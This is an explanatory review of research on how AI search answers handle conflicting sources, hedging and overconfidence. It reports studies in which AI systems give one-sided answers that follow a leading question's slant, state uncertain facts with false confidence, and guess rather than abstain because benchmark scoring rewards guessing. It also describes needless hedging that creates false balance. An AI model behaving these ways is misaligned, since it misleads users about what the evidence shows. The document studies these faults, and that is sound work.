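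Prompting the model to consider conflicts raised its failure rate on questions where the sources didn't conflict, from 21.6% to 25.3% when it predicted the category first and to 29.0% when a single prompt included all five category definitions. Presumably, a model prompted to check for disagreement sometimes reports it where there is none.

Whether predicting the category first is worthwhile depends on what people ask. It improved results by 37.1 percentage points on questions with conflicting opinions and worsened them by 3.7 points on questions without conflict. Considering only these two categories, the effects would cancel out if questions without conflict were ten times as common, and above that ratio the extra step would worsen more answers than it improved.

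In CONFLICTS the ratio is only 1.4 to 1, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, and ordinary searches probably contain fewer. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, which introduced the QACC collection, found that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can bring up conflicting pages on Google. Many of those conflicts will come from errors or old information rather than debates, so the ratio on a real search engine could be about ten to one or much higher.

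Hiding a dispute about whether diabetics should fast could hurt someone, while an unnecessary "reportedly" before the Titanic's sailing date does the reader little harm. Needless hedging is more harmful when it makes a settled medical or scientific question look open, which is why false balance comes up in the debate over what AI answers should show.

### Newer models and a more lenient judge

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the category test in October 2026 with the original prompt. On 406 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Setting the newer model to think for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

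The improvement is larger than it appears from the published score of 65.3%. When Khatri and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 questions, it scored 60.7%. Google may have changed the model since 2025, and the original paper did not specify some details of the set-up. Still, a newer model got three in ten questions wrong. The only general-purpose models tested were from Google's Flash line, so more powerful models might do better.

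Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. They cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and took less than a second per question. A search company could afford to check every query for conflicts this way, but many of the labels would be wrong.

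The most important result concerns the judge. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with the original plain prompt, and then scored them with judging instructions of their own. The share that behaved as expected was far higher than in 2025:

| Who judged the answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain prompt | Predicts category first | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Cattan and colleagues | 65.7% | 75.1% | 88.0% |
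| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Khatri and colleagues | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Khatri and colleagues | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

On questions with conflicting opinions, the plain prompt scored 82.4% with Khatri and colleagues' first judge. The 36.2% from 2025 is for the thinking version of the model, but Cattan and colleagues saw similar trends in the others, so the version is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Changes to the model since 2025 may explain some of it, but the main reason is probably different judging instructions. Khatri and colleagues say that their judge rates answers higher.

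Both teams checked their main judge against people on 100 answers, and it agreed with them 89% of the time in the first study and 92% in the second. The 92% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because about 90% of the sampled answers in that study passed. A judge that passed everything would therefore have agreed with people about 90% of the time. The people in the two studies may also have had different standards for what counts as reporting a debate.

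Neither team gave its judge the retrieved pages. Each judge could therefore check whether an answer described a debate, but not whether it included every position, so some answers that passed may have left one out.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used the same five categories in *From Evidence to Judgment*, with a new benchmark of 736 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human judgments of whether answers behaved as expected also varied, with a kappa of 0.67, and a panel of three models agreed with people at only 0.41. The panel agreed with people much more closely, at 0.78, on whether the sources supported an answer's claims. Checking an answer's grounding is therefore much easier to automate than checking whether it treats a conflict fairly.

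The 36.2% comes from one model and one strict standard, so it is a poor estimate of how often AI answers handle disputes well. The best-supported finding is that telling a model what kind of conflict it faces improves its answers, which was true with all three judges. It is less certain that answers improve when the model uses its own prediction of the conflict type, which is often wrong. They improved with two of the judges, but not with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

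*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on harder tasks. It gave nine models long research assignments, such as comparing the finances of eight carmakers. Failure to find the right information caused only 12% to 14% of errors. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, scored 34.2% on the part of the test that covers reconciling sources and admitting when a figure is unavailable. That score combines the two skills, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from conflicting sources.

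### Rare falsehoods and blurred lines

CONFLICTS has only five cases of misinformation, too few to show how models handle it. Cattan and colleagues think false pages are rare among the top ten results because search engines demote unreliable sites. To create more cases, Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and changed the answer on one page to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation and 28.1% as having no conflict. It also labeled 25.0% of the unaltered versions as having some kind of conflict, which could lead to needless hedging if an answer relied on its label.

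Yang and colleagues' set is much larger, with 1,004 cases of misinformation. GPT-5 found the right answer in 61.5% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. But GPT-5 wrote some of the false evidence, which may have affected its score. The set is also a poor measure of how often people come across false pages in ordinary searches.

CONFLICTS also does not test whether a model abstains when it should, because the researchers removed questions without relevant results. Mishra and colleagues included 128 questions that could not be answered from the supplied documents. Four small open-weight models almost never declined to answer these questions when given a short prompt. After training on examples that assessed each document and named the type of conflict before answering, the same models declined in most of the cases where they should have.

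Mishra and colleagues' reviewers chose the same category for 95% of the examples in their benchmark and 83% of those in their training data, so people can apply the scheme fairly consistently. But other researchers draw the lines between categories differently. In CONFLICTS, two sources that differ only in how specific they are do not conflict. Yang and colleagues count this as one of their six types of conflict, for example when one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and another names the germ that causes it. They want the answer to include both diagnoses and explain that they are compatible.

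The distinction between complementary information and conflicting opinions matters most because it determines whether the reader learns that there is a debate. When Khatri and colleagues replaced the choice among five categories with a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at once, all 11 decision models became less accurate. One model the team examined answered yes to that question almost as often for debates as for complementary answers, so it labeled most of the debates as complementary. The diabetes example shows how easily this can happen. One page recommends fasting for type 2 diabetes and another advises diabetics in general against it. Someone could reconcile them by saying that it depends on the patient, which might be good medical advice or might hide a real disagreement between doctors.

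Even the researchers' own examples can be disputed. The prompt that explains the categories illustrates misinformation with a page that gives Tel Aviv rather than Jerusalem as the capital of Israel. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and regards it as the capital, but most countries do not recognize it as the capital. A model that followed this example would treat one side of a diplomatic dispute as an error and leave it out of the answer.

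## ConflictScore and how to measure hidden disagreement

Older factuality scores miss source conflicts because they pool the evidence. FActScore, from 2023, splits an answer into short claims and reports the share that a set of documents supports. SAFE, from 2024, does much the same with passages from a web search. Both can count a claim as supported if one page supports it, even if another page contradicts it.

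Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft published *ConflictScore* in June 2026 to measure what such scores miss. Their metric keeps the documents separate.

### How the metric works

A model first splits the answer into claims. It then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarize the labels, and lower is better for both:

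- **CS-C** = claims in conflict ÷ all claims
- **CS-R** = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose an answer makes four claims:

| Claim | Supporting documents | Contradicting documents | In conflict? | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |

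CS-C is 2/4, or 0.5. CS-R is (0.25 + 0 + 0.50 + 0)/4, or about 0.19. A metric that pools the evidence would give this answer a perfect score, since every claim has some support. Claims 1 and 3 count equally toward CS-C, but claim 3 adds more to CS-R because its sources are more evenly split.

An answer that acknowledges disagreement can get lower scores, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. In September 2025 the researchers asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated, and it replied that vaccination "is strongly recommended" for everyone. Two of the four documents in their example support that reply, and two contradict it by listing exceptions, such as severe allergies. If the answer had recommended vaccination in general and mentioned the exceptions, all four documents would have supported some part of it, and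 the score would no longer have reflected the conflict.

The method is slow because an answer with 20 claims and ten sources needs 200 comparisons. Showing the model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictions in long texts, which is the same fault the metric is supposed to detect.

### How well it detects conflicts

To test the labeling step, the researchers assembled ConflictBench from existing collections. Each of its 2,293 items pairs a claim with a set of documents, and 1,280 of the items contain a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.94. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

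However, most of the items without a conflict were easy. For 934 of the 1,013, the researchers combined one supporting document with two documents about other questions. The other 79 came from ConflictingQA and used real web pages. On these 79, Gemini reported a nonexistent conflict 13 times and Claude Haiku 23 times. The overall score may therefore underestimate how common false alarms are on real search results.

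Some of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmark. The researchers examined 50 of them, about a third of the total, and attributed 28 to incorrect labels in the source collections. Another 11 involved internally inconsistent documents, such as a page that first suggests cats can read human emotions and then concludes that they can't read minds.

The metric gives each document only one label per claim, so it has no good way to treat a page that gives conflicting answers. The Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987 for the opening of Bob Marley's museum would be labeled as either supporting or contradicting 1987. Neither of the other two linked pages gave a definite date, so the metric would show no conflict for an answer of 1987.

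### Do instructions to be balanced help?

The researchers then scored whole reports. They took 100 ConflictingQA items with conflicting evidence and asked three models to write a three-paragraph report on the main subject of each. One prompt did not mention disagreement. A "balanced" prompt told the model to be cautious, hedge and consider all perspectives. A third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definitive claims unless the documents agreed. The average CS-C hardly changed:

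| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The biggest improvement was less than 0.02, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. In the CONFLICTS study, by contrast, a model reported debates properly far more often after it had predicted the type of conflict. Both results can be true because the CONFLICTS judge assessed the whole answer, while ConflictScore scores each claim separately. An answer can be balanced overall even if a document contradicts each of its claims.

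The festival shows how this could happen. Take the answer "The newspaper's figure is 40,000 and the council's is 25,000." If the metric keeps this as one claim, all three pages support part of it and both scores are 0. If it splits the sentence in two, the council's page may count against the first half, and the newspaper and the travel site against the second:

| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
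| "40,000 people attended" | 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Both figures, kept as one claim | 0 | 0 |
| Both figures, split into two claims | 1 | (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.50 |

After the split, the fair answer scores worse than the one-sided answer. A careful judge would avoid this because the council's page does not deny that the newspaper printed 40,000. But the instructions tell the judge to look for incompatible figures, and *ConflictScore* suggests that rules requiring attribution may have produced more claims of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". The flat scores could therefore mean that the models ignored the attribution rules or that the metric failed to credit the models for following them. Human ratings of the same reports would help settle this.

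### Planting a conflict and seeing who reports it

ConflictScore also misses any dispute that an answer leaves out. A report on aspartame that described only its chemistry might contain no contested claims and score a perfect 0, even if half the documents dealt with a possible link to cancer.

Planting conflicts in the documents avoids this problem, because the researchers know which conflicts a good report should mention. For *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in the files for 11 legal document-review tasks so that some documents contradicted others in 73 places. They then asked AI agents to write the usual report on warning signs, without telling them about the changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice in each of three set-ups.

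Agents working alone came across both versions of a number in 50.2% of cases but flagged the discrepancy in only 16.2%. In another set-up, a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to "worker" agents and write the report from what they sent back. The workers together found both versions in 68.7% of cases, but both reached the lead in only 24.4%, and the final report flagged the discrepancy in 13.2%. The best set-up let the lead choose whether to delegate, and it still flagged the discrepancy in only 24.2% of cases.

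Much of the loss with compulsory delegation came from the workers' summaries. When one worker had read both numbers, the report flagged the conflict 34.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% when different workers had read them. A worker who has seen only one number has no reason to think it is disputed and may leave it out.

These rates apply to small numerical discrepancies in long legal files, which are harder to notice than a public controversy. Still, they show whether the system failed to find the conflicting evidence or found it but left it out of its answer, which a score based only on the finished text cannot show.

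### Telling a model about the conflict

A conflict score can also serve as feedback. *ConflictScore* tests this on a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with two possible answers per question. Each model answered using ten documents from Google. If the metric found a conflict, the model received details of the conflict and answered again. For comparison, the same models answered once with a general instruction to watch for contradictions.

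| Model | Accuracy, first answer | Accuracy, general instruction | Accuracy, after feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 (74.0%) | 5 of 171 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 (37.2%) | 8 of 207 (3.9%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 7 of 182 (3.8%) |
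| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 (48.8%) | 3 of 184 (1.6%) |

The last two columns cover only questions on which the metric found a conflict. The models changed their wrong answers far more often than their right ones, so the feedback seems to have made them reconsider the answers that most needed it. A high correction rate alone would not show this, because with two options any change to a wrong answer makes it right.

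Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself, since the test never had models answer again without details of the conflict. The test also doesn't show whether feedback makes answers fairer, because the models had to choose one option and could not describe a disagreement.

In one of the cases where feedback made an answer wrong, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. The feedback was correct that the documents disagreed, but it didn't include which ones were right. The model then switched to "Yes, chewing gum is illegal", on the grounds that several authoritative documents mentioned fines for chewing, even though the prompt had instructed it to put accuracy ahead of agreement with the majority of sources.

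### Which sources do models believe?

ConflictScore weights all sources equally, so one conspiracy site is enough to put a well-established claim in conflict, and a developer who tried to lower the score could end up with false balance. Copied sources distort CS-R in the other direction, by making a dispute look smaller. The claim that 40,000 people attended the festival has a CS-R of 1/3, but if ten more travel sites copied the newspaper, it would fall to 1/13, or about 0.08, even though nobody had counted the crowd again.

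The researchers tried having gpt-oss-20b rate the trustworthiness of the documents before it reconsidered its answers. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Earlier work on how models choose between sources suggests why asking them to judge credibility may not help much.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) introduced the ConflictingQA collection in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, one of the first studies of this question. They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for a statement of each side and kept a page only if two models agreed on which side it took. They then showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and asked it to choose. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer matches the passage. For example, pairing a passage with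 five opposing passages, once in each order, gives ten trials. If the model's answer matches the passage in seven of them, its win rate is 70%.

The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, relied heavily on how relevant a passage looked. Passages won substantially more often with an added first line stating that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more objective either had no effect on its win rate or lowered it. When the researchers asked models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages won.

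These models are several generations old, and they had little information for judging credibility because Wan and colleagues did not explicitly include a page's address or date and told the models to use only the text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of naming the source in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models favored facts attributed to government agencies over those attributed to newspapers, and facts attributed to newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social media users.

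Repetition reversed this order. When the social media version appeared twice and the government version once, all 13 models favored the social media version, even if both copies came from the same account. But when the social media version appeared only once and named two accounts as its sources, the models still favored the government version. They were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it, which is the same mistake as counting the travel site as a second source for the festival.

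Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference between sources. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a fact was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. However, the repeated facts were exact copies, and the models only had to pick an option. Copied claims on the web are usually reworded, which makes them harder to recognize.

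### Training models to deal with conflict

Mishra and colleagues first published their training method in December 2025. They trained four models on 862 examples to write down each document's key fact and whether it supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. The models then name the type of conflict and either answer with citations or decline.

Training most clearly improved the models' ability to decline when they should. The F1 score for refusals was at most 0.429 for untrained models and at least 0.826 for trained ones. Prompting did not produce the same gain. When prompted to take notes on each document, three of the untrained models made none of the 128 refusals that were called for. Worked examples in the prompt raised this to between 32 and 85, depending on the model. The trained models also did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one, so they had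 learned the procedure and no longer needed it described.

Training had less effect on the answers themselves. The trained models gave the correct answer more often in only 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They also scored somewhat better on treating each type of conflict appropriately, but automatic judges measure this poorly. The method takes much more computation to run because it made outputs about ten times longer in the two models where the team compared them. Readers could in principle inspect the written judgments to see why the model set a source aside, but the study did not test whether they would do so or benefit from it.

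Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, exposed the process with numbers instead. Their system, TCR, published in January 2026, deals with conflicts between retrieved text and the model's own memory. It calculates three signals:

- **Topic match.** One component learns to place statements about the same thing close together, whether they agree or not.
- **Factual match.** A second component learns to place only statements that agree close together. A passage that scores high on topic and low on fact is probably relevant but contradictory.
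- **Answerability.** This estimates whether the model could answer from memory.

TCR feeds these signals to the model along with the question. On the team's own test of conflict detection, it scored an F1 of 84.3 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for prompting. Developers can also use the signals to predict what the model is likely to do. When answerability was below 0.3, the model replaced its own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when answerability was above 0.7.

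That pattern could be a problem if the model's memory is out of date. A model that was confident Hulk Hogan was alive might keep that answer after reading a news report of his death. The signals also don't settle a conflict between two retrieved pages, such as the newspaper's and the council's.

TCR did badly in a later test by other researchers. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, asked the same questions with correct, incomplete, false and contradictory background facts. They calculated the score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.0 with TCR and 27.5 without it. The test used facts from a database rather than web pages, and only a quarter of the cases had fully correct background facts, so it does not show that TCR would fail on an ordinary search engine.

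Pham Van and Tran argue that the trouble lies with any fixed rule for settling conflicts. If a share π of the documents is right, the expected score of such a rule is:

score = π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents)

The plain Llama model scored 55.7 when given correct documents and −19.1 when given wrong ones. If 90% of the documents are correct, its expected score is 0.9 × 55.7 − 0.1 × 19.1, or about 48. If only 10% are correct, it is about −12. A rule that relies more on the model's memory would do better when most documents are wrong and worse when most are correct, so the best rule depends on how reliable the documents usually are. The size of a disagreement can't be used to judge that reliability, because it is the same whichever side is wrong.

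Pham Van and Tran propose a system in which the model writes down relevant claims from memory, with a confidence for each. It then sets out the documents' claims, the model's claims and how the two relate. If the user needs a single answer, a final step chooses one or abstains, using an estimate of how often the documents are right. With the same Llama model, this system scored 35.0. But on 1,000 questions about housing law, it scored 2.0 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against 11.4 for the same model simply reading the documents. Qwen was wrong 60% of the time when answering from memory, so its memory was of little use as a second source.

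## Answers that sound surer than the evidence

An answer can sound too certain even when it omits no source. It may present a tentative finding as fact, or state a guess as firmly as something the model reliably gets right. Google's answer gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's museum opened, with no qualification, although one of its own links also gave 1986.

### Fewer words of doubt

Models seem to hedge less when they search. In the *Answer Bubbles* study of March 2026, Huang and colleagues put their 11,000 real queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Google, where they saved any AI Overview that appeared. They then used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count to measure the share of words in the answers that expressed tentativeness, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", or certainty, such as "always" and "never".

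| | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words per 1,000 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Certainty words per 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Ratio of certain to tentative words | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |

Tentative words were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews, than in answers from the model that did not search. Certainty words were also rarer, by 30% and 50% respectively, so the balance shifted only modestly toward certainty. The study's abstract overstates the change by describing it as a loss of hedging that leaves confident language intact.

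Search also made GPT-4o-mini's answers longer, so the number of tentative words per answer barely changed, from about 2.2 without search to 2.1 with it (average rate multiplied by average length). An AI Overview has fewer than one tentative word.

Only comparing the two GPT-4o-mini columns isolates the effect of searching. The 60% drop for Overviews also reflects a different model and a different mix of questions, because a Gemini model writes them and they appeared for only 57.8% of the queries. On technology questions, Overviews hedged 64% less than GPT-4o-mini with search, but the two hedged about equally on education, history and business.

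Less hedging may also be justified. When a model gives a film's release date from memory, it has good reason to write "I believe". Once it has read the studio's page, it can drop those words, and its stated confidence will match its accuracy better. The queries came from a collection of Google searches made around 2018, and many such searches are for a simple fact that one good page can settle. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so their counts cannot show when the model's confidence was justified.

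They also argue that the answers are less hedged than the sources warrant, but their word counts compare answers with other answers, not with the cited pages. A direct test would take hedged sentences from the sources and count how many appear in the answers without the hedge.

The evidence about sources is indirect. Both search systems drew disproportionately on pages with many causal and certainty words, such as "because" and "definitely", and drew less on highly subjective pages. A system that selects sources this way could produce an assertive answer even if it never overstated what a source said. The pattern could also arise because pages that state the requested fact plainly tend to be both more assertive and more useful.

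Counting tentative words can also be misleading for an individual answer. "The newspaper's figure is 40,000 and the council's is 25,000" contains no tentative words, yet it tells the reader exactly what is in doubt about the festival's attendance. "Perhaps 40,000 people attended" would score as more tentative, even though it leaves out the council's figure.

### Less variety in the text

A narrower range of content can also make an answer seem more settled. In an MIT study, Aral and colleagues found that AI results were less varied than traditional ones in every category of query. To measure variety, they converted each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between all pairs of pieces. A piece was a sentence or bullet point in an AI Overview, or the snippet under a link on the ordinary results page. An Overview with three sentences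 at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from one another scores 0.3.

They take the lower scores as support for the idea that AI "answers queries 'with one voice'". But some of the difference is unavoidable, because sentences in one short text share a subject and build on each other, while ten snippets come from ten pages written for different purposes. A paragraph from a good encyclopedia would probably also score lower than a results page.

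The measure is also poorly suited to finding disagreement. This kind of calculation rates "40,000 people attended" and "25,000 people attended" as very close in meaning, so an Overview that reported both figures could look more repetitive than one that gave a single figure and then described the fireworks.

### One side of a debate

Questions about public controversies give a more direct test, because anyone can check whether the answer includes arguments from both sides. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with expertise in fields such as medicine and computing each spent up to 90 minutes using Google and one AI search product: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. The researchers asked participants for their views on topics from the debate website ProCon, then gave them leading questions, such as why zoos should exist or why they should not.

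Nineteen of the 21 participants objected that the answers took the side implied by the question, and 16 that the answers sounded too confident. One said that an answer seemed to conform to the question even though its sources "spoke about all the negatives and positives". In that case the search had found both sides, but the answer left one out. Another participant called the tone the "God Voice". These numbers don't measure how often answers were faulty, because a single bad answer in a long session would be enough for a participant to complain. They also describe the products as they were in October 2024.

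Several of the same researchers then turned the complaints into measurements. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", to nine public systems and reported the results as of August 2025. A model split each answer into statements and labeled each one as for, against or neutral toward the position in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. The model also rated the confidence of the wording from 1 to 5, and a one-sided answer that scored 5 counted as overconfident.

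The table gives results for GPT-5 with ordinary web search and for five "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The last column is the overconfident share divided by the one-sided share.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Overconfident share of one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 28% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 31% |
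| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 9% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 24% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

More than 83% of answers from Perplexity's ordinary search mode were one-sided and more than 90% were very confident, so at least 73% were both. Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research reduces overconfidence. This is clearly true of Perplexity, but GPT-5's overconfidence rate barely changed, from 16.4% to 15.2%.

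Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided, and the one-sided answers never used strongly confident wording. Cautious wording therefore doesn't indicate that an answer covers both sides, or that it is well sourced. The judge model rarely rated Perplexity's deep research reports as overconfident, but it found that their listed sources failed to support 97.5% of the relevant statements. Its ratings of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), so the exact percentage may be off. Its confidence ratings were closer to people's (0.72).

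The ranking depends partly on how one-sidedness is defined. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements counts as one-sided because it lacks arguments for and against. Only 13.2% of Copilot's statements were relevant to the question, so some of the 94.8% of its answers counted as one-sided may not have argued for either side.

Long answers, on the other hand, pass easily. If each statement had a 2% chance of being an argument against the position in the question, a report of 142 statements, GPT-5's average in deep research mode, would contain at least one such argument 94% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁴²). A report of 24 statements, Gemini's average, would contain one 38% of the time. Length may explain part of GPT-5's lead, but more than half of its reports still gave only one side.

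GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both a debate question and its reverse. Either answer can be defended on its own, because the question asked for one side. Someone who asks why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels may be preparing for a debate and need exactly those arguments. That defense is less convincing for the two answers together, because two people with opposite hunches could each receive a long report with citations and become surer of being right.

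### Why guessing pays

Tone matters more because models do not reliably decline to answer when they do not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

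The paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. To write only true birthdays, a model would have to tell true ones from false ones, and the paper proves that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when telling true from false.

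This gives a simple estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The share that appears once is a guide to how many birthdays the text leaves out, because one that appears once could easily not have appeared at all.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while a blank earns 0, so a developer who selects for high scores should prefer a model that guesses every time.

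The same scoring favors false precision. "September 30" might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" probably will not, even if the model has no grounds to be more specific. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can answer the same 60 correctly. The first model leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68, so a leaderboard would rank it first.

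A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a test's designers want models to answer only when they are more than t confident, where t might be 75%. They can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, which here is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The average value of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For the 20% guess, it works out as follows:

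| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for an error | Average value of a 20% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.20 | Guess |
| 10% | 0.11 | +0.11 | Guess |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 | No difference |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | Abstain |

With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious model still scores 60, and the bluffing model falls to 68 − 32, or 36.

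Some tests already penalize errors, but Kalai and colleagues think a few specialized tests will not be enough while the main leaderboards reward bluffing. They want the designers of the dominant tests to change their scoring.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gives some evidence that incentives matter in practice. It describes training models with a reward for "I don't know", which works much like a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, then a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, less than abstaining. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, where a program can verify the answer, so the method may be harder to apply to open questions on the web.

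A penalty also works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 20% of the time will keep guessing at any threshold below 90%. The scheme doesn't account for conflicts between sources either. If the two festival figures are equally likely and the required confidence is 75%, the best-scoring response is "I don't know", which withholds both. The scoring would have to give an answer that reports both the newspaper's and the council's figures a higher score than a refusal.

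### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. A model wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering six fields that include law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

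The company published some of the questions, which could let developers train on them, but this does not seem to have distorted the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and finds an average difference of only 0.2 points.

Besides accuracy and the net score, the company reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include abstentions and partial answers. The cautious model in the example above has a rate of 0/40, or 0%, and the bluffing model 32/32, or 100%. In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models were far apart:

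| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate nearly tripled from medium to high effort, so part of the gap between Google's models and the others could come from comparing models at different settings. The gap is so large that the settings are unlikely to explain all of it.

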